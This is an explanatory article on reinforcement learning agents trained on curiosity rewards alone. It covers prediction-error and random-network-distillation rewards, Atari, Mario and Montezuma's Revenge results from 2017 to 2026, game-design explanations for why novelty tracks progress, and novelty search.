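# What reinforcement learning agents do when curiosity is their only reward

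## Training an agent on its own prediction error

Curiosity-driven learning is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Usually a person chooses the reward, such as points in a video game, and the program learns to get more of it. In curiosity-driven learning, the program earns reward for encountering things it failed to predict. Researchers have mostly added this reward to a game's own points to help the program explore where points are rare. Some have removed the points altogether, leaving a curiosity-only agent, which has no task or score to learn from. In a 2018 study of 54 games and simulations, many such agents made progress through the games anyway, while some did worse than random play.

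"Curiosity" here is the name of a reward formula and doesn't imply that the agent has an inner life. The puzzle is why a formula that doesn't specify a task should lead to competent play, and what we can learn from that about using one measurable quantity in place of the outcome someone wants.

### The basic terms

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*, an introductory tutorial, describes a loop between the two. At each step the agent receives an observation, which in a video game is usually the picture on the screen, and responds with an action, such as pressing the jump button. The environment changes, partly because of the action and partly on its own, and the agent receives a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent chooses an action for each observation using a rule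 called the policy. In the game experiments, the policy is a neural network that gives each available action a probability, so the agent sometimes takes unlikely actions.

Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the total reward over time and not just the reward at the next step. Most algorithms shrink distant rewards with a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number just below 1. Counting from the present step, the return is

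r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ determines how much future rewards count. Stanford's *RL Basics* course notes put the effective horizon at roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. A reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full size when γ is 0.99, but less than 0.003% when γ is 0.9. At 0.9, only the next ten steps or so have much influence.

A value function estimates the return from a given situation onward, assuming the agent keeps following its current policy. Many algorithms compare actual returns with this estimate. If an action leads to a higher return than predicted, training makes that action more probable, and if the return is lower, less probable. Because the estimate includes later rewards, a corridor that leads to treasure acquires a high value even though the corridor itself gives no reward.

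An episode is one run from a starting point to an end. In a game, it usually lasts from the opening screen to "game over", after which the environment resets.

Reinforcement learning works the same way wherever the reward comes from. Extrinsic reward comes from the environment and is tied to a task, like the score in a game. The agent computes intrinsic reward from its own experience, without reference to any task. In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2005) defined total reward as a combination of the two, such as their sum, and focused especially on the curiosity-only agent, whose extrinsic reward is zero at every step.

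Prediction error is one of several intrinsic rewards. A simpler one is based on how often the agent has visited each state, and it shrinks with each return visit. Counting visits works in a small maze with numbered squares but fails on screen images, because almost no image recurs exactly and nearly every count would stay at one. A prediction network avoids this problem because what it learns from one image carries over to similar ones.

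### Prediction error as the reward

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used this reward for the step from time t to time t+1:

r_t = ||f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})||²

- x_t is the observation at time t, a_t is the action the agent takes, and x_{t+1} is the observation that follows.
- φ (phi) is a network that turns an observation into a shorter list of numbers, its features.
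- f is the forward model, a second network. From the current observation and action, it predicts the features of the next observation.
- The double bars with the square mean: subtract the two lists entry by entry, square each difference and add up the results.

A perfect prediction therefore gives a reward of zero, and a large error gives a large reward. The squared error is a special case of surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what happened. The two are the same, apart from constants, when the model's uncertainty is a bell curve of fixed width around its prediction.

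Burda and colleagues measured the error on features because whole images are hard to predict and small irrelevant details can dominate a pixel-by-pixel error. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves in a breeze. The agent would keep earning reward from pixel errors, even though the leaves don't affect anything it does.

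After each batch of experience, training updates the forward model to reduce its prediction error and updates the policy to find actions that increase that same error. *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (Schmidhuber, 2019) describes this as a contest in which one network's loss is the other's gain. The policy can keep getting reward only by reaching situations that the forward model has not yet learned to predict.

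As an example with invented numbers, suppose an agent can open a door that swings shut again, so it can repeat the same transition any number of times. The view through the door has two features, with values 3 and 1. The forward model first predicts 1 and 0, and each repetition halves the difference between the predicted and actual values.

| Time the door opens | Predicted features | Actual features | Reward |
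|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0 | 3, 1 | 5 |
| Second | 2, 0.5 | 3, 1 | 1.25 |
| Third | 2.5, 0.75 | 3, 1 | 0.31 |
| Fourth | 2.75, 0.875 | 3, 1 | 0.08 |

After the fourth opening, all further repetitions combined would add less than 0.03. Suppose a different door, ten steps away, has rarely been opened and would still produce an error of 5. With γ at 0.99, that reward is now worth about 4.5, even if the agent earns nothing on the way. Leaving the first door therefore gives a much higher return, and training shifts the agent towards doing so. The prediction error at the second door then shrinks too as the agent keeps opening it.

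Prediction error is an unusual reward because it changes as the agent learns. A coin in a game gives the same reward on the thousandth collection as on the first, so a policy can settle into collecting coins. Prediction error shrinks as a behavior becomes familiar, so the most rewarding behavior keeps changing. Burda and colleagues consider this instability unavoidable in any reward for exploration, and they rescaled the rewards during training to help the value function adjust.

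The example also leaves out how the agent first finds something new. Training cannot steer it towards a door it has never come across, because the value function learns only from rewards the agent has already received. The agent has to find the door, or something that looks like it, by chance at least once. And the example assumes that practice always reduces the error. Prediction error can come from novelty (how unlike past experience a situation is), but a forward model may also fail because it is too limited for what it has to predict, or because the outcome is random, and then the reward never runs out.

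*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a second kind of curiosity reward, random network distillation (RND). It uses a target network with fixed random weights and a predictor network that learns to reproduce the target's output on the observations the agent collects. The reward is the predictor's error on the current observation, so computing it doesn't require predicting what happens next. The error tends to be low for familiar kinds of observation and high for unfamiliar ones.

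### From curiosity and boredom to Mario and Doom

The idea is decades older than the networks that made it practical for images. In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, Schmidhuber (1991) used two networks, a controller that chose actions and a model that predicted their consequences. The controller received a curiosity reward proportional to the model's errors. Boredom came from the same mechanism, because an action stopped producing reward once the model could predict its result.

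*Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback* (Schmidhuber, 1990) described the purpose of the curiosity reward as reinforcing actions that increase the model's knowledge about the world. But prediction error measures how wrong the model is, and is a poor guide to how much it will learn. Schmidhuber later wrote that the first version had "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that the model would improve wherever its error was high. A 1991 follow-up rewarded improvement instead, so that an agent would gain nothing from watching television static.

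In theory, learning progress is a better reward than prediction error, but Pathak and colleagues returned to plain prediction error in 2017 because they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. They tried to deal with irrelevant randomness by having the agent predict features instead of raw images. The features came from a network that learned to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it.

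In Schmidhuber's early experiments without external reward, a curious system's predictions improved much faster than those of a system exploring at random. Pathak and colleagues studied what the agent did rather than how well it predicted. They trained agents on the video games Doom, a 3-D shooter, and Super Mario Bros., using small grayscale images of the screen as observations.

The Doom map had nine rooms joined by corridors, and an episode without extrinsic reward lasted 2,100 steps. The farthest rooms were more than 250 steps from the start by the best route. The curiosity-only agent learned to follow corridors and pass from room to room, and it crossed the whole map many times. Agents acting at random often got stuck against a wall.

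In Mario, the agent learned to cross more than 30% of the first level with no reward from the game, and to kill or dodge enemies along the way. Killing and dodging enemies are emergent behaviors, meaning that the reward formula does not specify them. It has no term for enemies, survival or moving to the right. Pathak and colleagues suggested that an agent that dies early keeps seeing the same short stretch of the level, which becomes predictable and yields almost no reward, whereas an agent that gets past the enemies reaches places that still produce prediction errors. This explanation fits the formula well, but they did not test it separately.

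The agent got no further than a pit 38% of the way through the level. Clearing the pit takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and an agent that never lands on the far side gets no signal that it exists. This is the same problem as in the example of the undiscovered door. A larger reward for novelty would not have helped, because the agent had never reached the far side to receive it.

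Some of what the agent learned on the first level carried over to others, though how much depended on how familiar they looked. Pathak and colleagues ran the policy on the third level without further training, and it covered an average distance of 319 on their measure. An agent trained only on the third level, for as many iterations as the first agent had spent on the first, averaged 12. On the second level, a night scene that looks quite different, the unchanged policy averaged only 32. Further training there, still on curiosity alone, raised that to 466, compared with 400 for an agent trained from scratch on that level for the same number of iterations.

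When Pathak and colleagues continued curiosity training on the third level, the average distance fell from 319 to 98. Their explanation is that the agent reached a point it could not get past, while the forward model could already predict most of what came before that point. This left almost no reward to learn from, so the policy gradually got worse. They compared this to boredom. The decline also follows from the reward formula, under which an agent earns nothing for keeping a skill once its results have become predictable.

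These results were striking, but they came from only two games. In both, an agent that keeps moving keeps finding new scenery, so they may have been unusually well suited to a reward for prediction error. Burda and colleagues noted the following year that there had still been no systematic study of learning from intrinsic reward alone. It was unclear what such agents would do across dozens of environments, including games where the score has little to do with seeing anything new.

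## The 2018 experiments and the scores the agents reached

In August 2018, Burda and colleagues trained curiosity-only agents in 54 environments. Forty-eight were early Atari console games, which researchers often use as a benchmark. The rest were Super Mario Bros., a version of Pong with a curious agent on each side, two tasks from Roboschool (a physics simulator for robots) and two 3-D mazes in the Unity game engine. The range matters because many Atari games don't scroll through new scenery the way Mario does. Pong and Breakout, for example, take place on one screen.

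### How the agents trained

The agents learned from images alone. Burda and colleagues shrank each screen image to 84 by 84 grayscale pixels and gave the agent the last four images, because a single image doesn't show which way a ball is moving. In Atari and Mario, the game repeated each action for four frames. The network φ turned the images into 512 features, and the forward model predicted those features one step ahead.

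The policy learned through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how much one update can change the policy. PPO needs little tuning, so nearly the same settings could serve every environment. Training repeated this cycle:

1. In parallel, 128 copies of the game run under the current policy for 128 steps each, which yields 16,384 steps of experience.
2. The forward model's error at each step becomes the raw reward. The program divides it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the discounted reward totals.
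3. The program compares the returns with the value function's estimates and rescales the differences so that they average zero.
4. PPO goes over the batch several times and makes the better-than-expected actions more probable. Meanwhile the forward model learns to predict the same experience better.

Step 2 divides the prediction errors because their size differs between games and changes as the forward model learns. Dividing them all by one number keeps the rewards on a steady scale without changing which situations give the largest rewards at a given moment.

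The Roboschool and Unity experiments used 32 copies instead of 128, and one Mario experiment used 2,048. Unless they noted otherwise, Burda and colleagues ran each experiment three times with different random seeds and averaged the results. Three runs can be enough to show a large effect, but small differences between methods remain uncertain.

The researchers used the score only to evaluate the agents and never included it in the reward, although it stayed visible on the screen in games that display it. They also removed the end-of-episode signal, which could have leaked information about the score.

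The mazes are a partial exception to the curiosity-only design. In the published maze results, agents received curiosity reward plus a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the farthest of nine rooms. Agents with only the goal reward never found the goal, while agents with both rewards typically learned to reach it every time. These results are evidence that curiosity helps agents with a task someone has set, but they don't show what agents do when they have no set task.

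### Which features to predict

The reward depends on what the forward model has to predict, so Burda and colleagues compared four choices of the features φ on eight Atari games and Mario. They wanted features that were compact, kept all the important information and stayed the same during training. The reward is already unstable while the forward model is learning, and it becomes less stable if the features the model has to predict also change.

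- **Raw pixels** lose nothing and never change, but there are thousands of them. Agents that predicted pixels did badly in every environment.
- **Autoencoder features** come from a network that learns to compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. Agents using them did reasonably well, but training was somewhat unstable.
- **Inverse-dynamics features** are the kind Pathak and colleagues used in 2017, learned by inferring the agent's actions. They may leave out things the agent can't immediately affect.
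- **Random features** come from a network with fixed random weights. They are perfectly stable but may lose information.

Random features worked surprisingly well, given that the network producing them is never trained. Burda and colleagues suggested that the forward model learns more easily when its target is fixed, and that Atari images are simple enough for random features to preserve the important information. They then tested random and inverse-dynamics features on all 48 Atari games.

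### Atari scores against random play

Most scores rose during training. The curiosity-only agent scored higher than a random player in 75% of the Atari games with inverse-dynamics features, and in 70% with random features. It scored higher with inverse-dynamics features than with random ones in 55% of games. In some games, curiosity-only agents had scores comparable to those of agents trained on the score itself.

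The appendix to the same paper gives lower figures, about 71% for inverse-dynamics features and 67% for random ones. These count only the games in which the agent was ahead of random play for most of training, which excludes games where it took the lead late. Burda and colleagues did not specify when in training they measured the 75% and 70%, but a less demanding comparison, such as one near the end of training, would explain the difference. With 48 games, each worth about two percentage points, the two sets of figures differ by only one or two games.

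If training on curiosity raised or lowered scores at random, the agent would beat a random player in roughly half of the games. Three quarters is well above that. But random play is a low standard, since a random player presses buttons without regard to the screen. An agent that beats it by a few points counts the same in these percentages as one that plays well, so they show how often curiosity raised the score but very little about how good the play was.

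In the remaining games, the agents scored about the same as random play or worse. Burda and colleagues named Atlantis, in which the player shoots down ships attacking a city, and Ice Hockey as examples of games where the agents did worse than random. In some games, the agents appeared to be minimizing the score. The researchers suggested that the score may have little to do with exploration in those games, or that the agent may have explored poorly, but they didn't establish which reason applied to which game.

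Burda and colleagues also warned that the score was "just a proxy" for exploration. An agent can score points by accident while pursuing something else, or do something skillful that earns none. In Pong, for example, the agents' returns leveled off while their games kept getting longer. A score curve alone would not have shown this, so the videos they released of the agents in all 54 environments are also part of the evidence.

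### Mario with more copies, and a walking robot

The 2017 Mario agent had stopped at a pit 38% of the way through the first level. Burda and colleagues trained theirs about 100 times longer, with PPO and a faster simulator, and it got through several levels. When they raised the number of parallel copies from 128 to 2,048, an agent using random features reached 11 different levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

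The graph compares the runs with 128 and 2,048 copies after equal numbers of network updates, so at every point the larger run had used 16 times as much play. Burda and colleagues said explicitly that they were not claiming the agent learned efficiently from each frame. They took the result to mean that curiosity-only agents would improve as the underlying learning algorithm improved.

The reason more copies help is less certain. With thousands of games running at once, the agent is more likely to get past an obstacle like the pit by chance in at least one of them, and the novelty on the far side then gives the policy something to learn from. This is one likely explanation. Burda and colleagues offered another in the RND paper, where they argued that a policy has to learn to exploit novelty rewards before they vanish, because those rewards lead it to other new places.

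The August study also repeated the earlier test of whether Mario skills carry over to new levels. Agents trained on the opening level and then continued on another, with curiosity as the only reward throughout. Experience from the first level helped agents with either kind of feature on a new daytime level. On a night level with a different color scheme, it helped only the agents with inverse-dynamics features, and less than on the daytime level. So random features may be good enough for the level an agent trains on but poor for recognizing similar things in different colors. Burda and colleagues considered this finding preliminary, since it rests on two pairs of levels.

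Mario results also depend on how the rewards are programmed. In *RLeXplore*, Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) reimplemented eight intrinsic rewards and tested them on Mario without its score. Their version of the 2017 curiosity reward achieved 30% after 10 million steps, the same as the original. Their version of RIDE, which rewards actions that change the features a lot, reached 50%, against 23% for the original. They reported that their agents solved several levels without task rewards. They also reported that naive implementations of the same formulas could do much worse, so a poor result for a curiosity-only agent may be due to the code as much as the idea.

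The Roboschool ant is a simulated robot with eight controllable joints on a track. Its usual reward measures distance along the track, which is a poor guide to what a curiosity-only agent has learned, because that agent can walk in any direction. Burda and colleagues reported that movement resembling walking emerged, and supported this with a video, which is weaker evidence than a score. The result is still interesting because the agent's reward has no term for standing up or moving forward. They also needed substitutes for the score in juggling and two-player Pong, and used the number of bounces and the length of the games, respectively.

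### Montezuma's Revenge without the score

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player explores a dungeon full of traps and enemies and collects keys to open doors. The first level has 24 rooms, and even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. A random agent picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

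In their RND paper of October 2018, Burda and colleagues trained agents on this game with the RND reward alone. They used sticky actions, which means the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose, so memorizing an exact sequence of button presses doesn't work. Most experiments in the paper ran for 1.97 billion frames.

Some agents counted future reward only up to game over, while others kept counting through the restart. The agents that kept counting explored more rooms and scored higher. Among those, agents with a discount factor of 0.999 explored more rooms than agents with 0.99. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, 0.999 gives an effective horizon of about 1,000 steps instead of 100, which suits a game where interesting events are far apart. One of the five runs with this setting found 21 of the 24 rooms, and the best return was 6,700 in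 four of the five.

An average human scores 4,753 on the game. The previous record was 15 rooms and a best return of 6,600, from an agent that learned from both the score and a bonus for novelty. A curiosity-only agent had therefore matched or passed the record for both rooms and best return.

But both figures are records rather than typical results. The room count covers all the rooms an agent found over a whole training run, so the agent may never have visited 21 rooms in one game. The 6,700 points come from the best games, and Burda and colleagues noted that scores were not consistently high. The agent learns some scoring actions, such as taking a key, because they open the way to new rooms, but it has no incentive to keep doing them once they become repetitive.

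When the researchers added the score to the reward, their best agent often found 22 rooms, and they reported a final mean score of 8,152. The best curiosity-only run found nearly as many rooms. The agents differed more in how reliably they collected points.

### Later curiosity rewards

Two designs that came after the 2018 rewards show how much the choice of reward matters. In *Flow-based Intrinsic Curiosity Module*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2019) rewarded agents for seeing unfamiliar motion. Their network estimates how each part of the picture moved between two successive images, then shifts the pixels of each image to reconstruct the other. The reward is the reconstruction error, which is small for familiar kinds of motion.

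Yang and colleagues tested this reward on Mario and five Atari games, without giving the agents scores or an end-of-episode signal. Their agents reached high-scoring states more often than agents trained with each of three earlier curiosity rewards, including RND, in Mario, Crazy Climber, Enduro, Kung-Fu Master and Skiing, and did about equally well in Seaquest. In Enduro, a racing game, the curiosity-only agent outscored an agent trained on the score alone. The researchers had picked games in which the score depends on moving objects, which favors this reward, so the results don't show how it would perform across all 48 games.

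Guo, Thakoor and colleagues (2022), in *BYOL-Explore*, used a more elaborate forward model. It takes in the history of the game so far and predicts the features of observations up to eight steps ahead. The features come from a slowly updated copy of the agent's own network, so they improve with training but change gradually enough to be a usable target. The reward for a step is

r = max(ℓ/σ − μ, 0)

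where ℓ is the total prediction error for that step's observation, σ is a running standard deviation of those errors, and μ is a running average of ℓ/σ. Errors below the average earn nothing, which directs the agent to whatever it currently predicts worst.

Without the score, this agent explored an average of more than 20 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge over three runs, compared with 17 for the best published RND result. It counted future reward only up to game over, the setting in which the RND agents had explored less.

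Guo and colleagues also published curiosity-only scores for ten Atari games that are especially hard to explore. In the table below, ICM stands for the intrinsic curiosity module, a method Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017.

| Game | Average human | BYOL-Explore | RND | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 7,128 | 10,965 | 1,442 | 692 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 12.9 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 796 | 955 | 1,040 |
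| Hero | 30,826 | 22,079 | 16,964 | 2,567 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 5,147 | 2,306 | 3 |
| Pitfall | 6,464 | 1,499 | −84 | −8 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 5,496 | 4,309 | 469 |
| Q*bert | 13,455 | 200,081 | 12,233 | 1,062 |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 4,298 | 2,897 | 2,852 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 101 | 400 | 158 |

BYOL-Explore beat the average human in three of the ten games, by a factor of almost 15 in Q*bert. It was also the only method with a positive score in Pitfall. It scored below the average human in the other seven games, often by a wide margin, and an older method did better in Freeway, Gravitar and Venture. RND and ICM never reached the human average.

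RND scores 2,306 on Montezuma's Revenge in this table, far below the 6,700 from 2018, but the two scores were calculated differently. The 2018 score is the best return in a training run. For the table, Guo and colleagues averaged over ten games and three runs at each point in training, then took the highest average. They also trained their RND agents with a different algorithm and stopped counting reward at game over. In this setup, RND visited fewer rooms than in the 2018 experiments, but Guo and colleagues reproduced the published room counts by giving the policy a memory.

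Even the averages in the table overstate how well the agents usually played, because each comes from the best point in training. An agent that scored well for a while and then stopped visiting the parts of a game that earn points would keep its high mark. The table is still good evidence of what the agents became able to do at some point.

The same paper also reports results with the game score added to the reward. This raised BYOL-Explore's best average from 5,147 to 13,518 on Montezuma's Revenge and from 10,965 to 124,524 on Alien. In Freeway, where the player earns points by crossing a busy road, curiosity alone led the agent to cross often enough to average 13, and adding the score raised that to 32, just above the human average.

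Guo and colleagues also tested an agent with curiosity as its only reward on eight 3-D tasks that require handling objects in a particular order. The agent did not do very well on most of them, but it made some progress on two, one with a drawbridge and one with sensors on a wall.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (2023, posted in February 2025), Santana, Costa and Colombini trained curiosity-only agents on 18 Atari games. Their forward model consists of small modules that compete to process each image, with only some active at a time. They compared it with their own rerun of the 2018 method and reported the mean score over ten test games played after training, which is a better measure of typical play than a maximum.

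The new agent had the higher mean in 16 of the 18 games. It averaged 1,358 points against 380 in Ms. Pac-Man and 2,465 against 110 in Asterix, but did worse in Solaris and Gravitar. The averages are rough. In BattleZone, the agent's mean over the ten games was 6,300, with a standard deviation of 4,838.

Atlantis, one of the failures from 2018, is the most informative case. Random play earns about 10,000 points there, while the rerun of the 2018 method averaged 9,800 and the new agent averaged 47,540. This suggests that the original agent failed at least partly because it explored poorly, and that curiosity and the score are not fundamentally at odds in Atlantis. Santana and colleagues ended each episode when the agent died, which the 2018 study had deliberately avoided because it can reveal information about the score. But they say they used this setting in all their experiments, and the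 2018 method still did no better than random play under it, so this signal alone doesn't explain the improvement.

An agent can beat random play and still score far below a human. In Alien, random play earns about 200 points, the new agent averaged 536, and an average human scores more than 7,000. The agent would count as a success by the standard of the 2018 percentages. Training time may partly explain its low score, since Santana and colleagues trained for 50 to 170 million steps and capped training episodes at 4,500 steps.

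Some recent results that look like curiosity-only scores also used other rewards. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) reported progress on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, but their agent's reward in Atari was the game's score plus a weighted curiosity reward. Their agent did run on curiosity alone in a 3-D maze with 2,176 places to visit, and it reached about 1,348 of them on average across clean and noisy versions of the maze.

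Recent evidence from outside Atari is less favorable. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) compared two intrinsic rewards with an extrinsic reward tailored to an open-world game, using 13 agents trained on each for a million steps. The agents with the extrinsic reward did better on most measures of exploration. One of those measures, achievements per episode, closely resembles what the extrinsic reward is given for, so the comparison is partly biased toward that reward.

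In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) said that curiosity can replace extrinsic reward entirely in Atari games, but that Game Boy games such as Pokémon Red "cannot be cleared with curiosity alone". Their reward compares the current screen with every screen the agent has seen, and is larger the less it resembles any of them. The record of past screens resets at the start of each episode, so a repeated discovery brings the same reward in the next episode, whereas a reward based on prediction error would have faded. The agents often settled on a single route to one high-reward event, such as entering a new map. To get a wider range of behavior, the researchers trained new agents whose records already contained the screens that earlier agents had found.

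## Why seeking novelty advances many games

The curiosity reward contains no information about what counts as progress, so any match between reward and progress has to come from how the games are designed. Many games show new scenery, enemies and rules only after the player gets past an obstacle, such as a gap to jump, an opponent to beat or a door to unlock. Once the familiar part of a game has stopped producing prediction errors, the nearest source of new errors is often past an obstacle.

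### Unseen ground, broken walls and locked doors

Mario is the clearest case because its levels run from left to right, so an agent looking for new ground moves toward the finish. In a blog post accompanying the RND paper, OpenAI described the curiosity reward as particularly well suited to this game, because the agent cannot predict the details of an area it has just found. The secret rooms also fit this explanation, since they are as new to the agent as anything on the main route, even though a player can finish a level without entering them.

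Breakout takes place on a single screen, so the agent can't find novelty by reaching new areas. The player slides a paddle along the bottom to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, which disappear and give points when hit. In the August 2018 study, Burda and colleagues suggested that the novelty comes from the wall, because the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the ball knocks out more of them in succession. The agent collects points as a by-product of producing these patterns.

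The patterns take a long time to become familiar because there are so many of them. A wall of 100 bricks has one pattern when full, 100 with one brick missing, 4,950 with two missing, and 161,700 with three missing. The ball can't produce all of them, since it usually has to break the lower rows first, but the number it can produce still grows quickly. When the player runs out of lives, the full wall returns, which the agent has already seen many times.

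OpenAI reported spikes in the reward when the Breakout agent saw a new arrangement of bricks early in training, and again when it first cleared the level after several hours. These spikes are consistent with the agent learning to return the ball because doing so led to new arrangements of bricks, but it might have returned the ball for another reason, such as the difficulty of predicting the ball's movement. A version of the game with unbreakable bricks would help distinguish these explanations, but Burda and colleagues did not try one.

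In Montezuma's Revenge, players often earn points on the way to something new, such as when they collect keys that open doors to unseen rooms. Burda and colleagues plotted the RND reward through one game in which the agent passed 17 rooms, opened two doors and picked up a torch for the first time. The reward spiked when the agent picked up the torch, with smaller spikes when it passed difficult obstacles, narrowly escaped enemies or lost a life. The reward was therefore high at rare events in general, including some that set the player back.

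### A corridor and an open field

For novelty and progress to match, an agent must reach later parts of a game less often than earlier ones. Suppose a game has ten rooms in a row, each behind a locked door that takes some skill to open. If the agent has entered the first room 1,000 times, and half of its attempts at each later door fail and end the run, it has entered the second room about 500 times and the tenth only about twice.

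One novelty reward from earlier research is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited a room. It gives about 0.03 for the first room, 0.04 for the second and 0.7 for the tenth. The agent must pass through all the earlier rooms to reach a later one, so as long as it sometimes fails at every door, later rooms always have fewer visits. Ranking the rooms by novelty therefore gives the same order as ranking them by progress.

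Suppose an agent starts in an open field with 100 places around it, all equally new and equally easy to reach, and only one of them scores. The agent can't use novelty to tell which one. If it tries every place once before repeating any, it finds the scoring place after about 50 visits on average. An agent choosing at random would need 100, because it keeps going back to places it has already tried.

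Curiosity therefore halves the search for the scoring place but doesn't help the agent score again. That place is now as familiar as the other 99, so the agent has no reason to return to it more often than a random agent would. Both would return in about one of every 100 visits, while an agent trained on the score would go back every time.

Seeking novelty advances an agent through a game only if the agent gets past each obstacle by accident at least occasionally. The 2017 Mario agent reached a pit that it never managed to cross.

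### The designers' explanation

Many games are closer to the corridor than to the field, and Burda and colleagues suggested that game designers make them that way. They compared designers to architects, urban planners and gardeners, who also guide people through spaces, and wrote that designers may be very good at setting up curriculums, which are sequences of tasks that lead the player from easy to hard. They did not test this explanation, but they cited four works on games in support.

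OpenAI similarly observed that in many games the points form a curriculum, so even simple exploration is enough to learn the game. The exception for DQN, an influential early agent that learned Atari games from their scores, was Montezuma's Revenge, where it got 0% of the average human score. Curiosity-only agents still found more than half of that game's rooms, so a game's layout can guide an agent even when its points are too far apart to help.

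*MDA* (Hunicke, LeBlanc and Zubek, 2004), which Burda and colleagues cited, describes a game at three levels. Mechanics are the game's rules and components, dynamics are what those produce during play, and aesthetics are the emotional responses the designer wants from the player. The paper lists eight kinds of fun, including challenge ("game as obstacle course") and discovery ("game as uncharted territory"). A game that puts uncharted territory behind an obstacle course is much like the corridor.

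Designers don't always want a game to offer both challenge and discovery. Hunicke and colleagues list challenge but not discovery for the shooter Quake, discovery but not challenge for The Sims, and both for the role-playing game Final Fantasy. So if the match between novelty and progress comes from design, it should be strong in some games and weak in others.

Their discussion of pacing is less directly relevant. They trace dramatic tension to a rise, a release and an ending, and use Monopoly to show how a game can lose it. The richest players keep getting richer, and the others stop caring as the gap widens. A designer could tax the leaders or subsidize the players who are behind, testing and adjusting the amounts until the game stays close. This keeps the winner uncertain but adds nothing new to the board.

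Greg Costikyan's book *Uncertainty in Games* (2013), another work they cited, is also largely about suspense. In a review also titled *Uncertainty in Games*, Wong (2013) recounts Costikyan's starting example, in which you soon lose interest in racing your older brother because he wins every footrace. Costikyan then names eleven sources of uncertainty, some of which are closer to the novelty that a curious agent looks for.

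One source of uncertainty in games is hidden information, such as a map the player uncovers by exploring. To, Ali and colleagues (2016) point out in *Integrating Curiosity and Uncertainty in Game Design* that a secret the designer placed by hand can surprise a player only once. An agent's curiosity reward for finding it fades in much the same way. To and colleagues also describe what Costikyan calls narrative anticipation, which includes the way a game starts slowly and then builds tension. But Costikyan's list of uncertainties also includes dice and unpredictable opponents, which remain uncertain however long someone plays. Prediction error rises for these too, so uncertainty that makes a game enjoyable for people won't necessarily lead an agent through it.

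Designers also try to give players challenges that they have about an even chance of passing. *Mastering uncertainty* (Deterding, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people enjoy such challenges because people enjoy reducing their prediction error faster than they expected to. The curious agent in the 2018 experiments is rewarded for the error itself. This difference matters little as long as practice can remove the error, because the agent then has to move on to find more. If the proposal is right, games that people enjoy should contain plenty of error that practice can remove. However, the paper is theoretical and concerns human players.

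The design literature supports part of the explanation, since designers do ration surprises and adjust difficulty on purpose. But this doesn't show that any particular game awards points for finding new things, and works from 2004 and 2013 are indirect evidence about how people made Atari games decades earlier. These works are also about human players, who may finish a game only once, while an agent in training plays the same game thousands of times. *Uncertainty in Games by Greg Costikyan*, a review on a game designer's site, criticizes the book for barely discussing what happens after a player has mastered a game.

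### Novelty search and running out of simple behaviors

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) gave an explanation that doesn't rely on a helpful designer. There are only so many simple ways to behave, and once a search has tried them all, anything new has to be more complex. Their example is a two-legged robot that gets credit for doing something it hasn't done before. At first it can fall over in different ways, but after a few of those it can do something new only by staying up longer, and eventually only by walking.

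Their method, novelty search, is a form of evolutionary computation, in which a program keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly makes altered copies of the best ones. Usually the best are those closest to a goal. Novelty search picks the candidates whose behavior is least like anything before it. The novelty of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μ_k)) / k

where μ₁ to μ_k are the k most similar behaviors in the current population and in an archive of earlier discoveries, and dist is a measure of how different two behaviors are. This reward doesn't need a forward model, but the researchers have to decide what counts as a behavior and how to measure the difference.

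In the maze experiments, a neural network steered a simulated robot that could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. Goal-driven search favored robots that finished close to the goal, while novelty search favored robots that finished where few others had. Lehman and Stanley included dead ends that lead close to the goal, which can trap a search that only rewards getting closer. As a control, they ran a version that selected robots at random.

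The walking experiment used a two-legged robot whose only sensors detected contact at its feet. Each trial lasted 15 simulated seconds or until the robot fell. Goal-driven search rewarded distance from the start. Novelty search recorded the robot's position once a second and rewarded paths that differed from those of earlier robots.

| Experiment | Novelty search | Goal-driven search | Random selection |
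|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs that found a solution | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze, runs that found a solution | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |
| Walking, average distance over 50 runs | 4.04 m | 2.88 m | not tested |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average to find a solution, about a third of the 56,334 that goal-driven search needed. In the walking experiment, the best robot from novelty search covered 13.7 meters, while the best from goal-driven search covered 6.8. Four fifths of the novelty runs produced a repeating, step-like gait. More than 40% of the goal-driven runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps, probably because lunging forward and falling was the easiest way to gain a little distance.

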